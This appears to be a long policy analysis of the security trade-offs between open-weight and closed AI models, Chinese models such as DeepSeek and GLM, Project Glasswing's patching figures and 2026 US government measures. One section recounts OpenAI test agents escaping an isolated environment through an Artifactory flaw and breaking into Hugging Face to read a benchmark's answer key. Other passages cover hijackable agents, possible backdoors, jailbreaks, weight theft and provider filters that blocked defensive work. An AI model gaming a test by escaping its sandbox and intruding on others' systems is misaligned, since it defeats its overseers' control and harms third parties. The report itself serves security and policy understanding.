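DeepSeek's phone app collects a lot of data about its users and sends it to China, as Albergotti reported in 2025. South Korea temporarily removed the app from its app stores over allegations that DeepSeek had sent user data to China without consent, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Remler argues, partly from the National Intelligence Law of 2017, that Chinese companies can't refuse their intelligence services. The law gives the government a way to demand such data, but it isn't evidence that any official has read an American's chats.

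An app can also have security flaws, such as poor encryption that may let a stranger on the same network read the data it sends. A company that connects its own software directly to DeepSeek's servers avoids any flaws in the app, but its prompts still go to China. Users who download the weights and run the model without DeepSeek's app or servers avoid both problems.

When users run DeepSeek's models on an American cloud service, the cloud company receives their prompts instead of DeepSeek. Microsoft, for example, says its customers' data stays within systems it controls, but customers have to trust Microsoft on this.

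Self-hosting is the most private option only if the company secures its own systems. Stored prompts may contain passwords, contracts or medical details, and an attacker who breaks into the server can read them all.

For people who use a product built on a Chinese model, such as a coding assistant, it matters where the product's maker runs the model.

### Is openness to blame?

Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, replies in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. Which of them is right depends on the weakness. A simple test is to ask whether it would go away if the developer kept the weights private,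 or if the developer had done better work:

| Weakness | Would private weights remove it? | Would better work by the developer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies and malicious files | Yes, for customers of the developer's service | Partly, if the developer signs its files and uses a safe format |
| Attackers practising on an identical copy | Yes | No, but they might need many more attempts |
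| No filters or monitoring unless the user adds them | Yes, if the provider runs them | Partly, if the developer publishes filters with the model |
| A model that is unusually easy to hijack | No | Largely |
| Some remaining chance of hijacking | No | No |
| Prompts stored in China | No | No, unless the developer moves its servers |

Princen has a point about the first three rows, which are real drawbacks of openness for anyone who self-hosts, though a competent company can reduce them. The fourth row depends on the developer, and the fifth applies to every language model. Keeping the weights private would make the problem in the last row worse. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, American companies could no longer run its new models on their own machines or through an American host, and anyone who wanted to use them would have to send their data to DeepSeek.

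## Is open release worse for security than closed deployment?

For hacking, open release is probably worse than closed deployment when a model gives attackers an ability that no earlier open-weight model had, and otherwise makes little difference. Closed deployment can give defenders a few months to prepare. But it makes them depend on companies whose filters may block defensive work and whose security may not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights.

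### Worse than what?

Almost any useful tool helps some criminals, so showing that a hacker could use an open-weight model does little to show that open release is worse for security than closed deployment. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers should measure marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add to what closed models, existing technology or some other sensible reference point already make possible. For example, an open model adds no risk by repeating biology from Wikipedia.

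Their test has six steps. They worked through it for one kind of hacking, the automated search for software flaws, and much has changed since:

| Step | Kapoor and colleagues' answer, early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Agents also write exploits and carry out break-ins |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for finding flaws | They also have closed models and older open-weight ones |
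| Existing defences | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Some defenders also get restricted models early |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers using open models this way | Several campaigns ran mainly on DeepSeek, but who hosted it is unclear |
| Ease of defending | AI helps defenders find flaws and spot attacks | AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them |
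| Assumptions | Defenders have better tools and invest in using them, and the balance with attackers stays roughly stable | Defenders' lead is about four months, and models' abilities jumped in April |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in 2024, but it depended on the assumptions in the last row, which look much weaker now. Their argument about monitoring has held up well. A closed provider can watch how people use its model, but it may struggle to tell an attacker from a defender because searching code for flaws isn't necessarily misuse.

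The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. GLM-5.3 adds a great deal of risk compared with having no AI, but none compared with an unfiltered copy of Mythos 5, which criminals can't get. The fairest comparison is with what an attacker could use instead, which is an older open-weight model or a closed one whose filters and monitoring the attacker has to get around. By that standard, GLM-5.3 probably added significant risk, because the leading open-weight models before it had built no complete browser exploits in the same kind of test.

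Kapoor and colleagues note that their test doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release, so even a clear finding of added risk would not settle whether a developer should publish a model's weights.

### A head start for defenders

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how the model is used, recall it, or choose who gets it first. Early access matters because the same ability can be used to repair software or break into it. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

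Project Glasswing is the main attempt to use this time. When Anthropic launched it in April 2026, the company expected that other developers would soon match Mythos Preview's hacking ability and that some of them might not be careful. It therefore gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to the model so they could look for flaws in their own code. In June it decided to add roughly 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

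How much a head start is worth depends on how fast people install patches. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a patch exists on the first day and the share of systems without it halves every three months. Then:

share still unpatched = 0.5^(months ÷ 3)

On these assumptions, about 40 percent of systems are still open to attack after four months, and about 20 percent after seven. In July, UK AISI measured the lag at four to seven months, so a lag at the long end of that range would leave half as many systems open to attack as one at the short end.

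The patch usually doesn't exist on the first day, though. If finding the flaw and writing the patch take two months, only two months of a four-month head start remain for installing it, and about 63 percent of systems are still unpatched at the end. If the unpatched share halved every six weeks instead of every three months, a four-month head start would do as much good as an eight-month one at the slower rate.

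### What Glasswing has fixed

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress now depends on how fast people can check, report and patch them. The public counts for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, are much less impressive than the number of finds:

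| Count | Flaws | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dashboard, May 22 | 1,596 reported to 281 projects | 97 |
| VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's ledger, November 9 | 37,966 findings, 7,349 of them public | 217 |
| Anthropic's figures, late November | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 |

The May figures come from the dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026), and the late November ones from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The rows don't form a series. The most likely explanation for the gap between 217 and 629 fixes in counts three weeks apart is that the ledger's "fixed" label misses many patches. Even by the more favourable count, maintainers had patched only about one flaw in eight.

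VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the gap was widening. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger but recorded only 15 more fixes. Some findings were also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Reviewing such reports takes time that could be spent fixing real flaws.

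The security expert Bruce Schneier is even more critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its figures.

The open-source counts leave out much of the benefit, because a company that fixes its own private code has no reason to announce each fix. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If that is roughly right, a well-staffed company can make good use of a head start, while a volunteer project may gain little beyond a longer list of known problems. Each published patch also gives attackers a clue, and GLM-5.3 is good at turning such clues into exploits.

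Glasswing is therefore decent evidence that closed deployment can give defenders time, and rather weak evidence that most of them can use it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known example on the other side is a break-in at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. It happened over the weekend of July 11, 2026, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke in, though no person had told them to attack the site.

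OpenAI (2026) was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. To measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters that its public products use. The break-in then went like this:

1. The test environment had no direct internet access. It could only fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory. The models found a flaw in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about and used it to get out.
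2. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym, and looked for a way in.
4. They uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's processing machines run their commands.
5. From that machine they collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters. They reached the production database and read the answer key, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

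The models had broken into two companies' systems to cheat on a test. Hugging Face knew none of this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The disclosure says that a monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The intruders had reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models its users download.

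The security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had touched. It first sent them to leading closed models, which CBS News identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but the provider's filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

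OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. It has since shut down the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

### What the break-in does and doesn't prove

GLM-5.2 was behind the closed models at hacking, but nobody could refuse Hugging Face permission to use it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" in the middle of an attack. Kapoor and colleagues described this problem of filters that can't tell attackers from defenders in 2024, and in this case the filter hindered the defender.

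Vetting might solve part of this problem. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved security teams less restricted models, and it admitted Hugging Face after the break-in. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, it might have been able to use a closed model. But a company that has never suffered a serious attack may not think to apply, and companies that join would still have to send their records to the provider. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a self-hosted model before an emergency. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

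Customers can also lose access to a closed model for reasons unrelated to them. Forlini reports that Anthropic had to stop distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after the Trump administration applied export controls in response to a reported jailbreak of Fable. Fable was off the market for most of the month, according to Fortune (2026). A security team that relied on it would have needed another model at short notice, whereas a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would have kept working.

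David Sacks, the AI adviser, drew a stronger conclusion from the case, arguing that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already do. That makes sense for reading attack records, which GLM-5.2 could do well, but less so for writing the most difficult exploits. Closed models are still ahead there, so limiting them keeps from attackers a capability they can't download.

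Keeping weights private didn't protect Hugging Face, since the models that broke into it were closed, and one was a prototype that OpenAI had not released. But OpenAI could shut the prototype down within weeks. If it had published the weights, anyone could have kept running the model.

### The case for giving defenders the weights

A few days after the announcement, technology companies made the general argument to Washington in an open letter dated July 24. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft led the effort. More than 70 companies had signed when early news reports appeared, and the August version lists about 270. The signers include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers uncovered several of the hacking campaigns that used DeepSeek.

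Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues against a ban for three security reasons. Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. More people can look for problems in a model whose weights are public. Closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

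The first reason is the most convincing. Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations are a tiny fraction of those with networks to defend. Z.ai's site lists more than 2,400 flaws found by GLM models, which suggests that open-weight models can do useful defensive work, though the list doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed. A small hospital probably can't run a model of GLM-5.2's size itself. It can pay a host to do so, but then its records go to an outside company, as they would with a closed model.

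The second reason depends on comparing open models to open-source software, and the comparison is only partly valid. People who run an open-source web server have a reason to patch a newly found flaw because it puts them at risk. Misuse of a model instead endangers strangers, who have no say in which version the attacker runs. Openness therefore helps much more with backdoors and hijacking, which threaten the model's own users, than with misuse.

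### Amodei and Brockman reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on Anthropic's website. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

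Amodei disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, and thinks it "at least as likely" that attackers will gain more. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Defenders are better placed in software, where a company can sometimes write and install a patch within days. The biology example therefore shows that the balance can differ by subject, but it is weak evidence of whether attackers or defenders would gain more in hacking. Amodei wants developers to settle the matter by testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

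OpenAI did sign, though late. Fortune (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that "having more models is a good thing". He sounded more worried in his August 17 post, *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that OpenAI had begun giving only trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities, and that other companies then released open-weight models that were only a few months behind. He expected another such release at the end of August to make the threat grow much faster. This description fits GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai was about to publish.

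Brockman says defenders should hurry. He thinks AI could eventually help them more than attackers, because models can write more secure code and prove mathematically that a program has certain security properties. For example, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, including settings that would have let strangers send email in his name, and fixed them in about an hour. A bank would have to make repairs more carefully, because a bad change could stop payments. But most of the problems on his site came from ordinary neglect, which can allow serious damage, as the South Korean break-ins showed.

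All of these people have something to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to closed models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells more chips when more companies run models. Microsoft rents out servers to run them, and Hugging Face built its business on sharing open models. Brockman recommends OpenAI's products to defenders, although he adds that competitors also make suitable ones.

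Executives don't always take the position that would help their company. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models, even though one would help Anthropic's sales. That deserves somewhat more weight than his doubts about open weights or Delangue's enthusiasm for them, which suit their companies' interests, although a company risks little by opposing a ban that may never come.

### Are closed weights really out of reach?

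The case for closed deployment depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. If a thief copies them, the developer loses control of that copy, just as it would after an open release.

The research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It sorts attackers into five groups, from amateurs with small budgets to the best-resourced states. It estimates that an amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the developer's machine-learning software, while a top state would have a more than 80 percent chance. It also sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop one more of these groups.

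On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. Protothema explains that a company at that level can probably keep out ordinary criminals but not a sophisticated state. The ratings come from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

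The general finding is better supported than the exact rating. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully" at level three (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic admitted in August that its security was insufficient against the most advanced state hackers and sophisticated insiders, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

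ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. Rosen thinks that adequate protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting what employees can reach. This would slow development, so companies racing each other have a reason to put it off. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face case, when OpenAI's models got out of an environment that the company had considered highly isolated.

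Closed weights are therefore a decent barrier against criminals but a doubtful one against Chinese intelligence. Even if a spy agency stole Mythos 5, it would probably keep the model secret, so neither criminals nor a hospital that wanted to test its own network would get it. Publishing the weights would make the model available to all three.

A rival can also copy some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the closed model's answers, which the company sells. CNAS (2026) points out that this method, called distillation, gets around the protections that American companies have built against theft. Distillation doesn't reproduce the whole model, but Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

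### The answer changes with ability

A weak model adds almost nothing to what attackers have, so publishing it costs little and brings all the usual benefits. A strong one may also add little if an equally strong one is already public. The added risk is greatest when a release makes a new kind of attack available to people who couldn't get it before:

| Release | What attackers could already use | Likely added risk for hacking |
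|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI's stronger o3, which rarely refused hacking tasks | Small |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Weaker open-weight models, and closed ones with filters or vetting | Substantial |
| A second model equal to GLM-5.3, a month later | GLM-5.3 | Small |
| Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026 (imaginary) | Nothing close to it without vetting | Largest |

These are judgements, since nobody has measured how much any of these releases increased the harm attackers did. The hypothetical case in the last row still helps show what closed deployment achieved. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day as the makers of browsers and operating systems. Because Anthropic kept it closed, those makers in Glasswing got a head start of about four months.

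The pattern makes it difficult to set a fixed limit on what developers may publish. A model that would have been dangerous to release in April may be harmless in October, if others have caught up and defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. The first developer to release such a model also does most of the damage, because by the tenth release another similar model makes no difference.

### Does one country's restraint matter?

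Suppose an American developer has a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. Publishing its weights in May 2026 would have given attackers that ability about three months earlier than they got it, while publishing them in December would give attackers almost nothing new. Restraint by one country therefore delays attackers by roughly the time it takes somebody elsewhere to publish a similar model, which has recently been a matter of months.

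A three-month delay is shorter than people often hope for when they call for keeping models closed, but longer than their critics admit when they say Chinese developers will release one anyway. It can help a lot if defenders use the time to patch their systems. At the illustrative patching rate above, three months would halve the share of systems still open to attack.

Withholding American models also has security drawbacks. If American developers release no open-weight models and Chinese developers continue to, defenders who need a model they can run themselves will use a Chinese one, as Hugging Face did. They then accept any risk that it contains a backdoor, and criminals can still use the Chinese model to attack them.

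Amodei accepts that testing before release would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. Agreement on hacking looks harder to reach, since the US and Chinese governments hack each other. The closest to restraint on the Chinese side so far is Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. At the same illustrative rate, adding two weeks to a four-month head start would lower the unpatched share from about 40 percent to 35.

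## What has Washington done, and which worry does each measure address?

Washington's main measures keep some Chinese models off government computers. That protects agencies against backdoors and keeps their data out of China, but attackers can still use the copies they have. The measures against misuse mostly help defenders prepare, because the United States can't take back weights that a Chinese company has published. As of early December 2026, the government had not banned private companies from using Chinese models or forbidden developers to publish weights.

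### Earlier positions

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights and recommend policies. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for good. It advised the government to watch the risks, set thresholds in advance, and step in if a threshold was crossed and the added risk clearly outweighed the benefits.

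NTIA also warned that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open-weight model, since nobody can remove it afterwards. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. For hacking, that runway is about four months, based on CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3. The executive order of June 2026 gave agencies 60 days, about half that time, just to design a testing scheme.

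The report added that restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones. This matters more now than it did in 2024, when the seven open-model developers NTIA named as examples, including Meta, Google and France's Mistral, were all American or European. An American rule would have bound several of them directly, but it can't bind the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot in the same way.

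The Trump administration went further in favour of openness. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) left the decision to publish weights "fundamentally up to the developer" and called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get, and helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The plan also called for CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and to work with national security agencies on possible backdoors in adversaries' AI, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Since then, officials have mostly continued to encourage American open models and treat Chinese ones as a possible threat to their users.

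### The measures of 2026

| Measure | Status | Does it limit misuse? | Does it guard against backdoors? | Does it keep data out of China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, June | Ordered; open weights left out in August | Only for closed models whose developers take part | No | No |
| Help for defenders, June | Ordered | It makes targets harder to attack | No | No |
| Pentagon listing of Alibaba, June | In force | No | Partly, in defence contracts | Partly, in defence contracts |
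| DHS order against DeepSeek, July | In force | No | Yes, for DeepSeek in civilian agencies | Yes, for DeepSeek in civilian agencies |
| Chip licensing rule, November | In force | It may slow future Chinese models | No | No |
| Wider ban on Chinese models in federal work | Proposed by House committees | No | Yes, where it applies | Yes, where it applies |
| American open-weight initiative | Proposed by House committees | No, and it could add to the problem | Yes, for users who switch from Chinese models | Yes, for users who switch from Chinese services |

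### Voluntary testing, without open weights

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview had alarmed officials. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the testing scheme should work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
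2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose partners who will get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's scheme addresses the worry about misuse. Like Project Glasswing, it aims to give defenders a powerful model before attackers have anything similar. It resembles NTIA's idea of setting a threshold in advance, except that a developer whose model crosses the threshold doesn't have to do anything. The order expressly bars using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or permit for publishing a model.

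The order doesn't mention open weights or a developer's nationality. On August 4, White House officials told AI companies about an exemption for open-weight models, but its scope is unclear. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times first says that the scheme will spare Chinese companies' open-weight models, then describes a decision to spare open-weight models in general. It calls this decision a setback for Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The broader reading is probably right because it fits more of the report. But the government had not published the scheme by then and was considering keeping it private, so the wording could be narrower.

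The exemption changes very little for Chinese models. A Chinese company was never likely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, and the United States could not force it to. American testers can also examine Chinese models without the scheme. CAISI tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's online service before the weights were released, and it can download any model once its weights are public.

The exemption matters more if it covers American models. Suppose an American company is about to publish a model that can write browser exploits as well as GLM-5.3 can. Testing before release would be more useful for this model than for a closed one, because the company can't withdraw the weights if testers discover the danger after release. Such testing is also practical for open-weight models. Z.ai gave selected security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing its weights, and an American developer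 could give the NSA the same opportunity. A company could presumably still choose to ask the government for help outside the scheme.

### Help for defenders

The less well-known half of the June order may do more about misuse, because it doesn't depend on who made the attacker's model. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, which will coordinate the search for software flaws, verify them, and help distribute patches. It also directs DHS to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include the covered frontier models where appropriate.

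A clearinghouse could reduce the flood of duplicate or mistaken reports that the same volunteers can get from several AI tools, a problem Glasswing ran into. But it can't write and install every patch, and most of the delay has been in patching. The order also calls for officials to look for existing grants that could fund AI tools for finding flaws, but more money for this would only help if someone also paid for the repairs.

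Another section tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter American criminals, but it is much less of a threat to Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike ties to Chinese espionage and that is presumably beyond the reach of American courts.

### The order against DeepSeek

DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on July 24, but the public didn't see it until October 19. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to June 26, but most other reports give the July date.) The order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and stop buying them. It also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. Defence and intelligence systems come under separate authorities.

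Parts of the government had acted against DeepSeek before the new order. The Defense Information Systems Agency moved to block it in January 2025, Commerce Department bureaus banned it from government devices that March, and Congress restricted it in intelligence systems in December, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. The new order replaced a patchwork of restrictions with one rule for civilian agencies. It does not apply to private companies or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

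The order rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal supply chains, and a council of agencies that reviews such risks had recommended it. Its reasons, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) and MeriTalk report them, apply unevenly to the different ways of using DeepSeek:

| Reason that DHS gave | DeepSeek's own app or service | DeepSeek's weights on an American server |
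|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers go to China, where the state can demand data | Applies | Does not apply |
| Creating an account hands over personal details, and DeepSeek may track users | Applies | Does not apply |
| Researchers found critical flaws in the iPhone app | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Possible | Possible |
| The models may give inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | Applies | Applies |

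The order's ban also covers an American company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights in Virginia. The first three reasons don't justify removing such a product, so DHS has to rely mostly on the fourth, and the research it cited for that reason was about the iPhone app.

A better argument for the wider ban was CAISI's 2025 finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than agents built on American ones. That is a good reason to keep DeepSeek-based agents away from government email. Nobody has publicly found a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, but testers can't rule one out, and an agency with plenty of alternatives loses little by avoiding the risk. The order seems sensible for government systems, even though some of its stated evidence is about something else.

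Agencies could ask for an exemption or more time. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that they had to apply within 60 days of the order. Counted from July 24, that deadline fell on September 22, almost four weeks before the order became public. The agencies presumably knew about the order, but a small software company selling to them might not have. DHS will review the order every year.

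The order names only DeepSeek, so agencies can still use GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or Qwen unless another rule forbids it. Agencies may also fail to remove products built on DeepSeek's technology because they don't know what those products are built on. A supplier may not know either, for example if it bought a coding tool from a company that adapted a renamed model.

### Lists, licences and chips

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers tied to China's military. On June 8, 2026, it added Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, and the search company Baidu, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A ban on direct defence contracts with the listed companies took effect on June 30. Alibaba denied having military ties and threatened to sue, Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports. The listing is a judgement about the company and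 didn't require a test of Qwen. It may also not cover the most common way of using Qwen, because people who download the free weights don't sign a contract with Alibaba.

Some officials wanted to go further over the summer. The administration had already dropped the Commerce Department's draft rules on Chinese open-source models, and it imposed no general restriction after the tougher rhetoric in July. Z.ai's case suggests that blacklisting a developer would have done little to prevent misuse. The company, listed as Zhipu on the Entity List, could still publish GLM-5.3 because the list restricts its purchases from American firms but doesn't stop it from releasing models.

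Chip controls act earlier, when a model is being trained. Training takes a great deal of computing power, so a developer with fewer advanced chips may produce weaker models or take longer. In July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for certain chip shipments to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The rule closes one way around the limits on selling chips to China itself.

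Chip limits are the only measure in force that could make attackers' future open-weight models worse, but it is hard to say by how much. As GLM-5.3 showed, a developer can greatly improve a model's hacking ability without building a new base model, the most expensive part of training. Chip limits also can't weaken a model that is already public.

Congress may tighten chip export limits further. As of November 23, a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, but the version the House had passed had no comparable provision. Another House bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences. A House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January.

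### What the House committees recommend

On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee published the results of their seven-month inquiry. The report's 12 recommendations fall into five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing the copying of American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. The most important ones would extend the DeepSeek order in three ways, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

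In one proposal, the committees want to keep all Chinese-made models out of federal systems. Agencies are now free to replace DeepSeek with Kimi, and this would stop them from doing so.

A ban on Chinese models could also cover the work that contractors do for the government. At present, a contractor's programmers might use a Chinese model to write software for an agency without including the model in the finished product. If the model had a backdoor that inserted security flaws, those flaws would end up on government computers. Banning contractors from using Chinese models on federal work would address this, though an agency would have trouble checking which model each programmer had used.

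The last is to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. A lot would depend on what counts as sensitive. A model that can operate pumps is clearly more dangerous to a town than one that sorts customer complaints. But the complaints may contain addresses and account numbers, and an agent that reads them might also have access to other systems.

The committees would also bar organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. This may have less effect than it seems, because the weights are free. It could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when a closed provider's filters blocked its investigation, and a small hospital in the same position might need a model it can run on short notice. The tools promised to rural hospitals in the June order could offset this harm if they are delivered and don't refuse to process real attack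 code.

### Is it Huawei again?

The chairmen defend acting early by pointing to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

The comparison is good on one point. Companies are choosing Chinese models for the same reasons that carriers chose Huawei, and may end up relying on them before anyone has decided whether that is wise. The chairmen say that replacing a model can take months of work and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

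The comparison with telecom equipment is weaker on other points. Replacing a model requires no work on cell towers, and companies that buy through routers like OpenRouter can change models easily. A downloaded model keeps working without its maker, so Beijing can't switch it off. Beijing could, however, stop Chinese companies from publishing new models. In October it proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, according to KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Losing access to new Chinese models would be a serious problem for an American company that depends on them to stay competitive, but it wouldn't make the company's computers easier to break into.

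The committees offer less evidence on security than on dependence. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* quoted Moolenaar as saying, when the inquiry began, that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The final report makes the more careful claim that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary tests may not detect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system might have hard-to-detect problems. He thinks companies should plan for that wherever a model comes from.

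DoorDash told the committees that it already treats everything going into and out of a model as untrusted, checks files against their cryptographic fingerprints, and allows only secure file formats. These precautions protect against altered files, hijacking and backdoors, and they work on American models too.

Uren is right that any model could have a hidden flaw, but he slightly overstates his case. There is particular reason to worry about some models, because their makers might have to obey a hostile intelligence service. The report also has a classified annex, so the chairmen may know more than they could publish.

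Distillation is a separate complaint. It harms the American developers whose models rivals copy, and punishing it would not make a published model any safer. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes an April bill that would have the government identify offenders and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them.

### An American replacement

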